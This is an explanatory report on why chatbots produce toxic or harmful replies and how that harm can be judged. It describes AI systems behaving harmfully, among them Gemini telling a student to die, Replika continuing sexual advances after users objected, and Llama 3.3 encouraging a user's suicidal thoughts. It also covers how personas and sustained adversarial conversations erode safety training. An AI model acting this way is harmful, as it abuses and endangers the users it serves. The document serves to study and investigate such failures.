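A system prompt that describes a cruel character makes cruel words more probable. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, made the first large measurement of this. They gave the ChatGPT model of March 2023 one of 90 personas, including politicians, dictators, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a bad person", and collected about half a million outputs, which they scored with Perspective. On questions about countries, religions, professions and similar subjects, the results included:

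| Persona | Average toxicity | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

The persona made answers nastier and refusals rarer. However, most of the requests asked for something negative, and the researchers kept the most toxic of five answers to each. When the same model continued pieces of text, half of them already toxic, the dictators' average toxicity score was only 0.16, against 0.09 without a persona. The main finding, that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic, therefore applies to users who ask a nasty character for something nasty. It is weak evidence of how a game's innkeeper would answer a question about the weather.

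In a later study of how personas affect long conversations, *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with each. At ten points they inserted test questions, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. At the start, the characters answered more of the harmful questions than the same models did without a persona, but they also refused more of the harmless ones. Over time the models stayed in character less and refused harmful questions about as often as they did without a persona. A reply that comes from the persona is thus more likely early in a session.

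A model's state before it receives a question also matters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open models moved from its usual pattern when they played each of 275 roles. The further a model had moved, the more often it answered the next question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance did not fully explain the harmful answers, since the "demon" role produced more of them than the "angel" role, though both were about equally far from the usual assistant.

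*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. A studio that wants a better villain may train the model further on role-play, but *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites work showing that such training can weaken safety for some characters and scenarios. The fault may then lie in the studio's own training, even if it rented the original model. When players got Fortnite's Darth Vader to swear, the persona was one possible cause to check, and any added role-play training was another.

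### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It wrote that ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but much later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured such a decline in three open models. They used two harmful requests, one for medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every step and followed all 2,048 paths, and they did this ten times. For long ones, they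 sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request. The paper counts messages from both sides, so its "depth 11" is the chatbot's sixth reply and "depth 101" is its 51st.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | At sixth reply | At 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
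| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall came within six replies, an ordinary length for a conversation. The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful over time while the chatbot's replies became less safe, so the earlier conversation probably contributed to the change. However, the study covers only two requests and relies on one classifier, and its unsafe replies gave dangerous information rather than insults. Salmani and Lewis stress that they have not shown that length alone caused the fall, because the user's pressure and the chatbot's concessions also built up as the conversation went on.

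The characters that became safer over 100 rounds support that caution. Their users asked about favourite books or requested travel plans and did not press them towards anything harmful, which suggests that the content of a conversation matters more than its length.

Users can also put pressure on a chatbot without meaning to misuse it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 810 simulated conversations, each of at most ten turns, between nine commercial models and users with symptoms such as mania, psychosis or depression. On average the replies became more worrying from turn to turn, fastest with mania and psychosis, although some conversations stayed safe throughout and others recovered. The simulated users had instructions to look for failures, so the scores don't describe an average conversation.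 *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Without a system prompt about teenage users, failure rates over diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager merely pushed back on an answer.

Emotional subjects may cause some of this drift by themselves. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their usual assistant behaviour when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the model's own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. The user's latest message was a good predictor of how far the model was from its usual behaviour, so an investigator should test the final message before blaming the whole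 history.

### Misfiring features and gaps in the filter

Products add features to the model, such as games, reminders, camera functions and scripted questions. A feature can start at the wrong moment because the software misrecognized a word or misinterpreted a request. A line that is harmless in its intended context may then be alarming, which is why the Alexa case about a clothing question belongs under this cause. The deployer has to fix the trigger, since more safety training would not help when the model may have worked as intended or played no part.

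A gap in the output filter is never the only cause of a toxic reply, since something else must have produced it. The gap still matters for responsibility because the filter was the last chance to stop the reply. OpenAI reported cases in which its classifier let content through, usually because it underestimated the severity. Investigators should be able to tell from the log whether the classifier made such a mistake, the cut-off was set too high, or the filter was switched off. A filter that checks one reply at a time also misses harm that builds up over several supportive-looking replies, as Weilnhammer and colleagues point out about mental health.

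### What safety training changed between 2022 and 2026

The chatbots that Si and colleagues tested in 2022 had little built-in protection, so the researchers tried adding some. A safety filter worked best, but the chatbots still gave toxic replies to 0.5% to 3.8% of the researchers' provoking questions, depending on the chatbot.

Developers have since moved much of the protection into the model. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to refuse self-harm instructions and respond supportively. With GPT-5 in August 2025, it added "safe completions", which train the model to help as much as it safely can, for instance by giving a general answer without the dangerous details. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16%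 for harm to others. ChatGPT can now also use short safety notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so outsiders can't tell how many failures remain.

Training of this kind has made unprovoked abuse much rarer, as the before-and-after test of Llama 3.1 8B showed. It has reduced, but not removed, the effects of hostile users, personas and long conversations. Lu and colleagues conclude that it "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant role, and the abusive text that the model learned from still affects its probabilities. Safety training can't repair a misfiring feature or a broken filter. It may help a model resist hostile text from the web, but the deployer still decides what to fetch.

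### Replaying the conversation

Investigators can look for a likely cause in the log, then test it by replaying the conversation with one message changed. Weilnhammer and colleagues replayed 482 of their simulated conversations. In each, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, then had the chatbot answer the message before it again, both as originally written and in a calmer version. The calmer message led to much safer replies. They also tried replacing the concerning reply with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. This made later replies slightly safer, by about 0.4 points, for at least five turns.

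Running the original again is essential. A reply that someone picked out for being unusually bad will often be milder the second time, even if nothing has changed. For a real complaint, the procedure is:

1. Keep the full log and any stored memory, and save both before anyone updates the product.
2. Replay the conversation many times with the same model version, system prompt and settings, and count the toxic replies. If the reply turns up once in 100 runs on average, 100 replays will miss it about 37% of the time.
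3. Change one element, such as the persona, the fetched passage, the wording of the last message or the earlier conversation. Replay it as often as before, then restore that element and change the next.

Suppose an investigator replays a conversation with a game character 100 times and gets 18 toxic replies. Removing the persona reduces that to one, while making the user politer reduces it only to 17. The persona is then the main cause, and the user's rudeness hardly mattered. If removing either the persona or the fetched text stops the toxic replies, both were needed to produce them, and whoever controlled either one could have prevented the harm. If no single change makes a difference, two causes may each be enough to produce the replies, and the investigator should try removing possible causes in pairs. These tests require the original model. If the developer has withdrawn it, a replay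 can only show how its successor behaves.

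## Judging the hurt done by the words themselves

A reply can be toxic without hurting anyone. The same insult from a smart speaker may amuse one person and keep another awake, so a reviewer has to judge the hurt separately from the words. Some harm comes only later, when a user acts on what the chatbot said, and this takes different evidence to prove. The main doubt about immediate hurt is whether an insult can hurt someone who knows it came from a machine.

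### The theory that people treat computers as people

In the 1990s the communication researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in their Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory that people respond socially to computers whether they mean to or not. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, sets out the reasoning. For almost all of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so human brains evolved fast, automatic reactions to social signals. Computers arrived too recently for brains to evolve a separate reaction to them. When a computer praises somebody, the old reaction starts automatically, even if the person knows the computer has no feelings. Reeves and Nass thought this was true of everyone, regardless of age or experience with computers.

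If they are right, knowing that an insult came from a machine does little to protect people from it. One objection is that people get used to machines and learn not to be bothered by their insults.

Heyselaar's own experiment gives the objection some support. It repeated a 1994 study in which a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer's performance on the same computer, and others on an identical one in the next room. In the original study, with 10 students in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if students were too polite to criticise the computer they were using. In Heyselaar's version, with 132 people, both groups gave an average of 5.7. The difference between the group averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was −0.03. Researchers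 usually call a value of 0.2 on this measure, Cohen's d, small and 0.8 large.

Heyselaar concludes that people may treat a technology socially only while it is new. The paper acknowledges that participants may instead have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two were connected. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, because they are new and give much stronger social signals than a desktop computer. This is reasonable, but the paper presents it as an assumption, not a result.

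The 1994 study and its replication tested whether people are polite to computers. A person who feels no need to flatter a computer may still dislike hearing it call them worthless. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) has a similar limitation. It disputes that people's exchanges with AI assistants mirror their exchanges with one another, but it discusses insults that users direct at assistants, so it doesn't show that insults from an assistant are harmless. Experiments in which a machine treats people badly provide better evidence.

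### Exclusion by a computer

Most of these experiments used exclusion instead of insults. In Cyberball, an on-screen game of catch, included players get the ball a third of the time, while an excluded player gets it once or twice at the start and never again. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, the psychologist Kipling Williams describes an early online study with 1,486 participants from 62 countries. After only a few minutes of exclusion, players were sad and angry, and they reported lower self-esteem, less sense of belonging, and less control and meaning in their lives.

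*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants and found an average effect size of more than 1.4 (Cohen's d). If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player felt worse than about 92% of included players.

Those players could still imagine that real people were snubbing them. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) tried to remove this explanation by convincing participants that they were playing against a computer. The researchers expected the exclusion to stop hurting, but players still reported lower belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence. The effect was comparable to being excluded by people. However, the figure of 1.4 is an average over Cyberball studies, so it does not measure the effect of a computer's behaviour specifically.

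This is good evidence that people can feel bad about how a machine treats them even when they know it is a machine. It doesn't fully prove Reeves and Nass's explanation, because some of the excluded players' loss of control may come from having nothing to do during the game.

A newer experiment, reported in *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), used conversation instead of a ball game. Ameca, a humanoid robot, gave practice job interviews to 35 international students in groups of five, choosing whom to ask each question. The researchers gave each student an exclusion score, which was 1 minus the student's share of the questions and responses, so an equal share of 20% gives a score of 0.8. Students' sense of being ignored rose sharply above a score of 0.894, when they were getting about 11% of the robot's attention, or roughly half an equal share.

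Students who got less attention felt less recognised and included (standardised effect −0.44). Their mood also tended to fall more, but that effect (−0.25) could have been chance. The robot's gaze software favoured some standing positions, and the researchers did not assign anyone to be left out. Of the 35 students, 22 thought their position had influenced the robot more than their answers had. Even so, those who felt ignored reported feeling worse. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, and its small sample makes the exact threshold uncertain.

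Leaving someone out is not a toxic reply, and an insult may hurt more or less than being ignored. The closest experiment on insults used a robot that belittled its opponent.

### A robot that disparaged its opponent

In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), 40 people played a game against Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat across the table. Pepper made encouraging remarks to half of them, such as "I have to say you are a great player," and discouraging remarks to the other half, with "terrible" in place of "great". The remarks did not depend on how well anyone was playing.

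After 35 rounds, the players who had heard discouraging remarks rated themselves as less happy (p = 0.037) and liked the activity less. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but its test statistic corresponds to a moderate correlation of about 0.33 between the robot's manner and the player's mood.

The researchers wanted to know whether the remarks made people play worse, too. In each round a player chose one of eight gates. Each gate had a reward R, a penalty Y and a probability g that a guard was behind it, so its expected value was

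U = R(1 − g) − gY

The researchers assumed that players choose better gates more often, but not always. The probability of choosing gate c is then

q(c) = exp(λU(c)) / Σ exp(λU(j))

where the sum runs over all eight gates. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more reliably the player picks the best gate. The estimate was 0.58 for players who heard encouragement and 0.51 for those who heard disparagement. Put another way, a gate worth one point more than another was about 1.79 times as likely to be chosen by an encouraged player and 1.66 times as likely by a discouraged one.

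Roth and colleagues conclude that discouraging remarks made people play less rationally, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the finding about mood. The difference in λ is small, and 16 of the 20 discouraged players beat the robot, compared with 15 of the 20 encouraged ones. Some participants played a second session with the robot's manner reversed. Between sessions, λ rose from 0.39 to 0.49 among those who heard disparagement first and from 0.23 to 0.30 among those who heard encouragement first. Because both groups improved and the group that started ahead stayed ahead, practice and individual ability may have mattered more than the robot's remarks.

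The study had no group with a neutral or silent robot, so the difference in mood may come partly from encouragement cheering people up. The researchers measured mood right after the game and did not follow up with the players. "Terrible player" is also mild compared with the replies that lead to complaints.

The interviews still help show whether people dismiss what machines say to them. One player said of the robot's remarks, "It kept making me doubt myself." Another disliked some of them even though, in the player's words, "that's the way it was programmed so I can't blame it".

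### Criticism from software and from a boss

Two recent experiments compared criticism from an AI with the same kind of criticism from a manager. In *The Impact of AI Negative Feedback vs. Leader Negative Feedback* (2025), with about 290 Chinese participants, negative feedback from an AI led to less shame than feedback from a manager (3.34 against 3.59), but also to less confidence in one's own abilities (2.37 against 2.61). Both differences are small (Cohen's d of about 0.24).

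*Shame or Anger?* (2026) found a larger gap in shame, which averaged 2.88 for feedback from an AI and 3.57 for feedback from a leader. Anger was higher for the AI, at 2.25 compared with 2.05 for the leader. Calculated from the averages and spreads, Cohen's d is about 0.9 for shame and 0.3 for anger.

The results suggest that people feel less ashamed when a machine judges them than when a person does, perhaps because a machine can't think less of them, but that they may resent its verdict more. A company therefore has some basis for arguing that its chatbot's insult was less humiliating than the same insult from an employee, but not that the customer can't have minded. However, both experiments concerned criticism of someone's work, so neither comparison shows how people react to plain abuse.

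### What users posted about Replika

Researchers can't ethically have a chatbot threaten or sexually harass people to study the harm, so most evidence on serious abuse comes from users who chose to report it. The largest collections of reports are about Replika, Luka's companion chatbot, which has more than 10 million registered users.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected posts from the main Replika forum on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. They extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, mostly from screenshots, and identified 10,371 that contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot. They sorted these into 13 kinds. The following are the ones closest to toxic replies:

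| Behaviour | Excerpts | Share of harmful excerpts | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | 1,678 | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| Physical aggression, mostly in role-play | 825 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Verbal abuse | 658 | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Biased opinion | 314 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 304 | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The verbal abuse included "You're worthless" and "You're a failure". The user who was called a failure swore back. Most of the other harmful excerpts were not toxic in the sense of insulting, threatening or urging harm. The largest group, 1,931 excerpts, contained false or misleading information. In another 1,358, the chatbot disregarded the user's feelings, for instance by changing the subject when a parent said that their daughter had been bullied. It would therefore be wrong to say that 29% of the excerpts were toxic, and even more wrong to say that of Replika conversations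 in general.

The total may also be too high. Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts and found harmful behaviour in 454, or 22.7%. The language model GPT-4o labelled the other 33,390. To reach the published total, it must have marked about 29.7% of them as harmful, and that difference is too large to be chance. If the human readers were right, the model's count should be nearly a quarter lower.

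These are also counts of what the chatbot did, not of people it hurt. Zhang and colleagues included potential harm, where the user expressed no distress but the behaviour could have had bad consequences. Some users had set out to provoke the chatbot. In one popular challenge on the forum, people gave Replika imaginary weapons to see what it would do.

To separate such cases, the researchers classified the chatbot's role by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a perpetrator if it starts and carries out the behaviour itself, as with an unprovoked insult, and an instigator if it encourages the user, unprompted, to do something harmful. If the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator when it actively helps and an enabler when it approves or fails to object. The perpetrator role matters most for judging hurt caused by the words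 alone, while the other roles matter more for judging what the user did next.

### Complaints of sexual harassment

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied Google Play Store reviews of the same chatbot. They began with 154,315 reviews from September 2017 to October 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and kept the 35,105 that were negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. Two people checked the flagged reviews and rejected 240, which left 800. They didn't check the other 34,065 for complaints the model had missed, so the true number among these reviews could be higher.

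Each of the 800 reviews could fall into several groups. In 177, users described advances that continued after they objected, and in 106 they described unwanted exchanges of photos. In 93, the chatbot began a romantic or sexual conversation and then prompted the user to pay for more. In 85, users reported that safeguards had failed. One had set Replika to act as a brother to avoid flirting, but it still flirted. The largest group, 317 reviews, had too little detail to classify further.

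The timing of the complaints makes them more believable as a whole. They peaked at just under 3% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when the app began to send erotic selfies from male avatars as well as female ones. After Italy's data protection agency took action against Replika, Luka restricted the sexual features and complaints fell sharply. Invented or mistaken complaints would probably not follow changes to the app so closely, although press coverage may also have encouraged people to complain.

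Neither Replika study can show how common the abuse was. People who post screenshots or write angry reviews differ from the millions who do neither, and nobody knows how many conversations went unreported. A screenshot may leave out what the user typed earlier, and a short review rarely gives the writer's age, state of mind or previous experiences. The reports can still show that many users independently described the same behaviour and that a good number were upset by it. This helps someone with a similar complaint, because it makes a company's claim of an isolated accident harder to believe.

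### Comments nobody asked for

Replika's users chose to talk to a chatbot, but Comment Robert, a chatbot run by the Chinese social network Weibo, picks people's posts and comments on them uninvited. Users who have received its comments share them in an online community called the Robert Victims Alliance, which has more than 390,000 members. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,946 of these exchanges from 2024.

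Many users liked the comments, so the community's name is misleading. Some gave Robert affectionate nicknames, and people who had posted something sad often sounded more cheerful after its reply. Others were angry or disappointed, sometimes by comments that looked friendly. A remark can seem sarcastic or insincere to the person it concerns even if an outsider sees nothing wrong with it.

The Perspective API gave Robert's comments low toxicity and insult scores on average. Chen and colleagues therefore reread low-scoring comments that had upset people. They found exaggerated praise that users took as mockery, as well as jokes about self-harm. In one case, an earlier version of Robert answered a troubled post by cheerfully suggesting a way for the user to injure themselves. A low score should not count as evidence that a complainant is oversensitive.

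Users chose which exchanges to submit, so the collection shows a wide range of reactions to one chatbot but does not show what share of recipients felt hurt.

### The student whom Gemini told to die

In 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was getting help from Google's chatbot Gemini with homework about the challenges that ageing adults face. Gemini then produced a message addressed to "you, human", which called Reddy "a burden on society" and ended, "Please die. Please."

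"I freaked out," Reddy said in CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die"*. "My heart was racing." Reddy's sister Sumedha, who was sitting nearby, told CBS News in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* that they were both "thoroughly freaked out". Reddy wanted someone held responsible.

The reply is toxic on any reasonable reading. It demeans the user and urges the user to die, and it came during a homework session, with no fictional frame that could excuse it. Reddy knew that Gemini was a chatbot, and the message still caused alarm, which is some evidence against the objection that people shrug off what machines say. Some people may find such a message more frightening from a chatbot, because they can't tell why it appeared or whether it will happen again.

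The reports show an immediate fright, which two people described, but not a lasting injury, which would take evidence from the following weeks or months. The outcome could have been much worse for a user who was already thinking about suicide, and the harm would then depend on what they did next.

### Telling the kinds of hurt apart

"The chatbot upset me" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs greatly. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024), which examines the psychological risks of chatbots, lists offensive language, demeaning content, bullying and threats separately. It also separates what the chatbot did from effects on the user, such as a loss of trust. An interviewer can do the same by asking first what the chatbot said and then what changed for the person afterwards.

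| Kind of hurt | Evidence that a machine can cause it | How long researchers followed people |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Experiments with exclusion and a disparaging robot; many users' reports | Usually minutes |
| Humiliation | Experiments on criticism at work; users' reports of insults | Immediate reactions |
| Group-based insult | Users' screenshots | No follow-up |
| Unwanted sexual talk | Users' reviews and screenshots | No follow-up |
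| Lasting psychological injury | Individual users' own accounts | No follow-up |

Distress is the easiest harm to accept without further proof, since a brief fright or a bad mood is a normal reaction to abuse. How quickly it passes is less certain. Hartgerink and colleagues found that the time since exclusion did not predict how strong the effect was at the last measurement, but these studies mostly cover a single session. Zadro, Boland and Richardson reported in 2006 that 45 minutes after a short exclusion, people with high social anxiety still felt it more than others did, so a reviewer should not assume that everyone recovers at the same speed.

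Humiliation probably depends on who else is listening. The criticism experiments suggest that a machine's judgement causes less shame than a boss's, but a chatbot that insults someone aloud in front of their family also exposes them to the family's judgement. None of the experiments tested this. When someone complains about a smart speaker, it is worth recording who was in the room and how they reacted.

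A group-based insult can hurt people who never spoke to the chatbot. When Replika called gay people perverted, the remark was about every gay person who read the screenshot, whether or not the user was gay. The 314 excerpts that Zhang and colleagues labelled as biased range from subtle stereotypes to a call to kill minorities, so the count is a poor measure of their severity. The studies didn't measure how members of the insulted groups felt.

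The log often contains the best evidence of unwanted sexual talk, because the user has typed "no" or "stop" and the chatbot has carried on. An adult who chose a romantic setting has agreed to some sexual content but not all of it, and a few of the complaints about Replika came from such users. Children can't agree to any of it, and in 21 of the 800 reviews the writers identified themselves as minors. They mostly expressed disgust rather than fear. Since few reviews give an age, the number of minors may be higher.

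The evidence is weakest for lasting psychological injury. Some Replika reviewers wrote of panic attacks, sleepless nights or trauma, and one had installed the app because of existing anxiety. Their accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but a review can't establish a diagnosis, show whether the symptoms lasted, or separate the chatbot's effect from earlier problems. That requires a clinical assessment, ideally with records from before the reply, and the law has its own tests for recognising such an injury. Someone who handles a complaint can help by recording the person's symptoms soon after the event and asking about them again some weeks later.

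## Judging the harm when a user acts on the reply

Some replies do little damage until the user acts on them. A teenager who reads "your parents don't need to know" may find it kind, but later come to harm by hiding something a parent needed to know. To judge these cases, a reviewer has to find out what the user did after the reply, what harm followed, and whether it would have happened without the reply.

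### Starting it, agreeing with it, and posing as an expert

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a chatbot can be unsafe. In the "instigator" effect, the chatbot produces the harmful content itself, as Tay did. In the "yea-sayer" effect, it goes along with something harmful the user said. For example, when a tester told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo answered "Heck women:(". In the "impostor" effect, the chatbot gives unsafe advice where the user needs an expert, as when an eating-disorder charity's bot gave dieting tips.

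A reviewer can often recognise an instigating reply without the rest of the conversation, although the audience still matters. Dinan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that read out a news article saying Santa Claus was "definitely dead", which is a problem only if a child is listening. A reviewer can't judge a yea-sayer's reply without the message before it, since "I agree with you!" can be friendly or appalling. To judge an impostor's reply, the reviewer may need help from a doctor or a pharmacist.

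Bad advice isn't toxic unless it urges something harmful, and most of it is error rather than abuse. But it injures people the same way a toxic instruction does, when they act on it. It is also easier to study, because doctors can judge which actions would be dangerous.

### Medical questions to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant

In the classic experiment, run at Northeastern University in the winter of 2017–18, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues gave 54 people written scenarios about medicines and emergencies (*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, 2018). The participants questioned conversational assistants in their own words, then said what they would do. An internist and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death).

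Participants settled on an action in 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused harm, including 27 that could have been fatal.

| Assistant | Tasks | No action reported | Potentially harmful | Potentially fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 2 | 2 |
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 27 | 18 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 20 | 7 |

Alexa looks safest only because it rarely gave a usable answer. Assistants built on large language models answer almost anything, so they lack this accidental protection.

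In one task, a participant played a patient on the opioid painkiller OxyContin and asked Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant concluded that it was safe to drink until ten, a potentially fatal mistake. Siri had given no advice, and a toxicity classifier would not have flagged its reply.

The 49 harmful actions make up 29% of the tasks that ended in an action, but 12% of all tasks. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, a follow-up study, gives the 29% as a share of "queries", which could easily be mistaken for all tasks. Neither figure measures how often harm occurs in everyday use, because nobody took a real medicine and the researchers deliberately wrote scenarios that were too hard for the assistants.

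Bickmore and colleagues also assigned blame for 44 of the harmful cases. They blamed the assistant alone in 13, the user alone in 20 and both in 11. In four of the shared cases, the user first asked a complete question, the assistant failed to handle it, and the user then tried a shorter version that left out important facts. A company that says "the customer never mentioned the allergy" may therefore be right about the last message but overlook an earlier one that did mention it.

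### People with chatbots, and chatbots alone

The closest modern successor is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

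When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group was better at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do. On these tasks, the chatbots did not help people make safer decisions, but they did not clearly make those decisions worse.

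In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated patients, who did better than the real people and whose results only weakly predicted how the real people did. That warning about testing still applies, since nearly all the newer tests use scripted messages.

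### Emergencies that newer chatbots underrate

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the feature had underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

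That percentage comes from only four case descriptions, which covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

The answer format also mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four cases to six other models. The models underrated the urgency 17% of the time in the original exam-like format, which required a letter from A to D, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. But all the free-text "failures" had recommended same-day care. They counted as failures because the top of the scale was "emergency department now". Someone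 judging a real complaint can avoid this problem by reading the advice itself, since "see a doctor today" is much safer than "wait two days".

Other tests found lower rates:

- Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots underrated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. Of all their errors, 97% were on the cautious side. The test messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every relevant fact, which is more than most people in a crisis would type.
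- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 8% of the high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each.
- *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had physicians check 888 answers from four older chatbots. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% were unsafe.

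Chatbots now recognise most emergencies when the user describes them fully. The cases they miss tend to lack an obvious warning sign. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that chatbots often noticed a severe decline but did not treat it as an emergency because the person wasn't violent or actively suicidal.

### Replies about suicide and self-harm

A chatbot can fail a suicidal person by giving dangerous information or by leaving out help. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for dangerous information in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each through the consumer app and 100 times each through the interface for software developers. Clinicians had already rated how risky it would be to answer each question.

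The chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions in 4.6% of replies through the apps and 24.8% through the developer interface. This difference matters for games and household devices because their makers usually build on the developer interface. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a game character about suicidal thoughts when the studio has added no protection of its own. They tested the interface without a system prompt, so a product with sensible instructions would probably do better. A direct answer is not always harmful. It may give a public health statistic, and someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts needs a direct answer.

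Chatbots now fail more often by leaving out help than by including harmful content. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations whose user messages came from clinicians and crisis counsellors. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one necessary step towards getting help. In 5.5% of the conversations with a missed step, the model gave the user no way to reach a person.

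Automatic safeguards can fail unexpectedly. ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a crisis line, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it appeared for only 4 of 14 case descriptions involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on the danger.

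A toxic reply can also be more dangerous if a parent has stopped checking because they trust alerts that may not arrive. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. ChatGPT did keep refusing explicit sexual role-play.

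### Who is more likely to be hurt

Young children may follow an instruction because they don't know why it is dangerous. An adult would have seen the problem at once when Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old touch a coin to the prongs of a half-inserted plug, or when the talking bear Kumma told testers where to find knives. The studies that tested medical advice on people included only adults, so they don't show how much more often a six-year-old would act on a bad reply.

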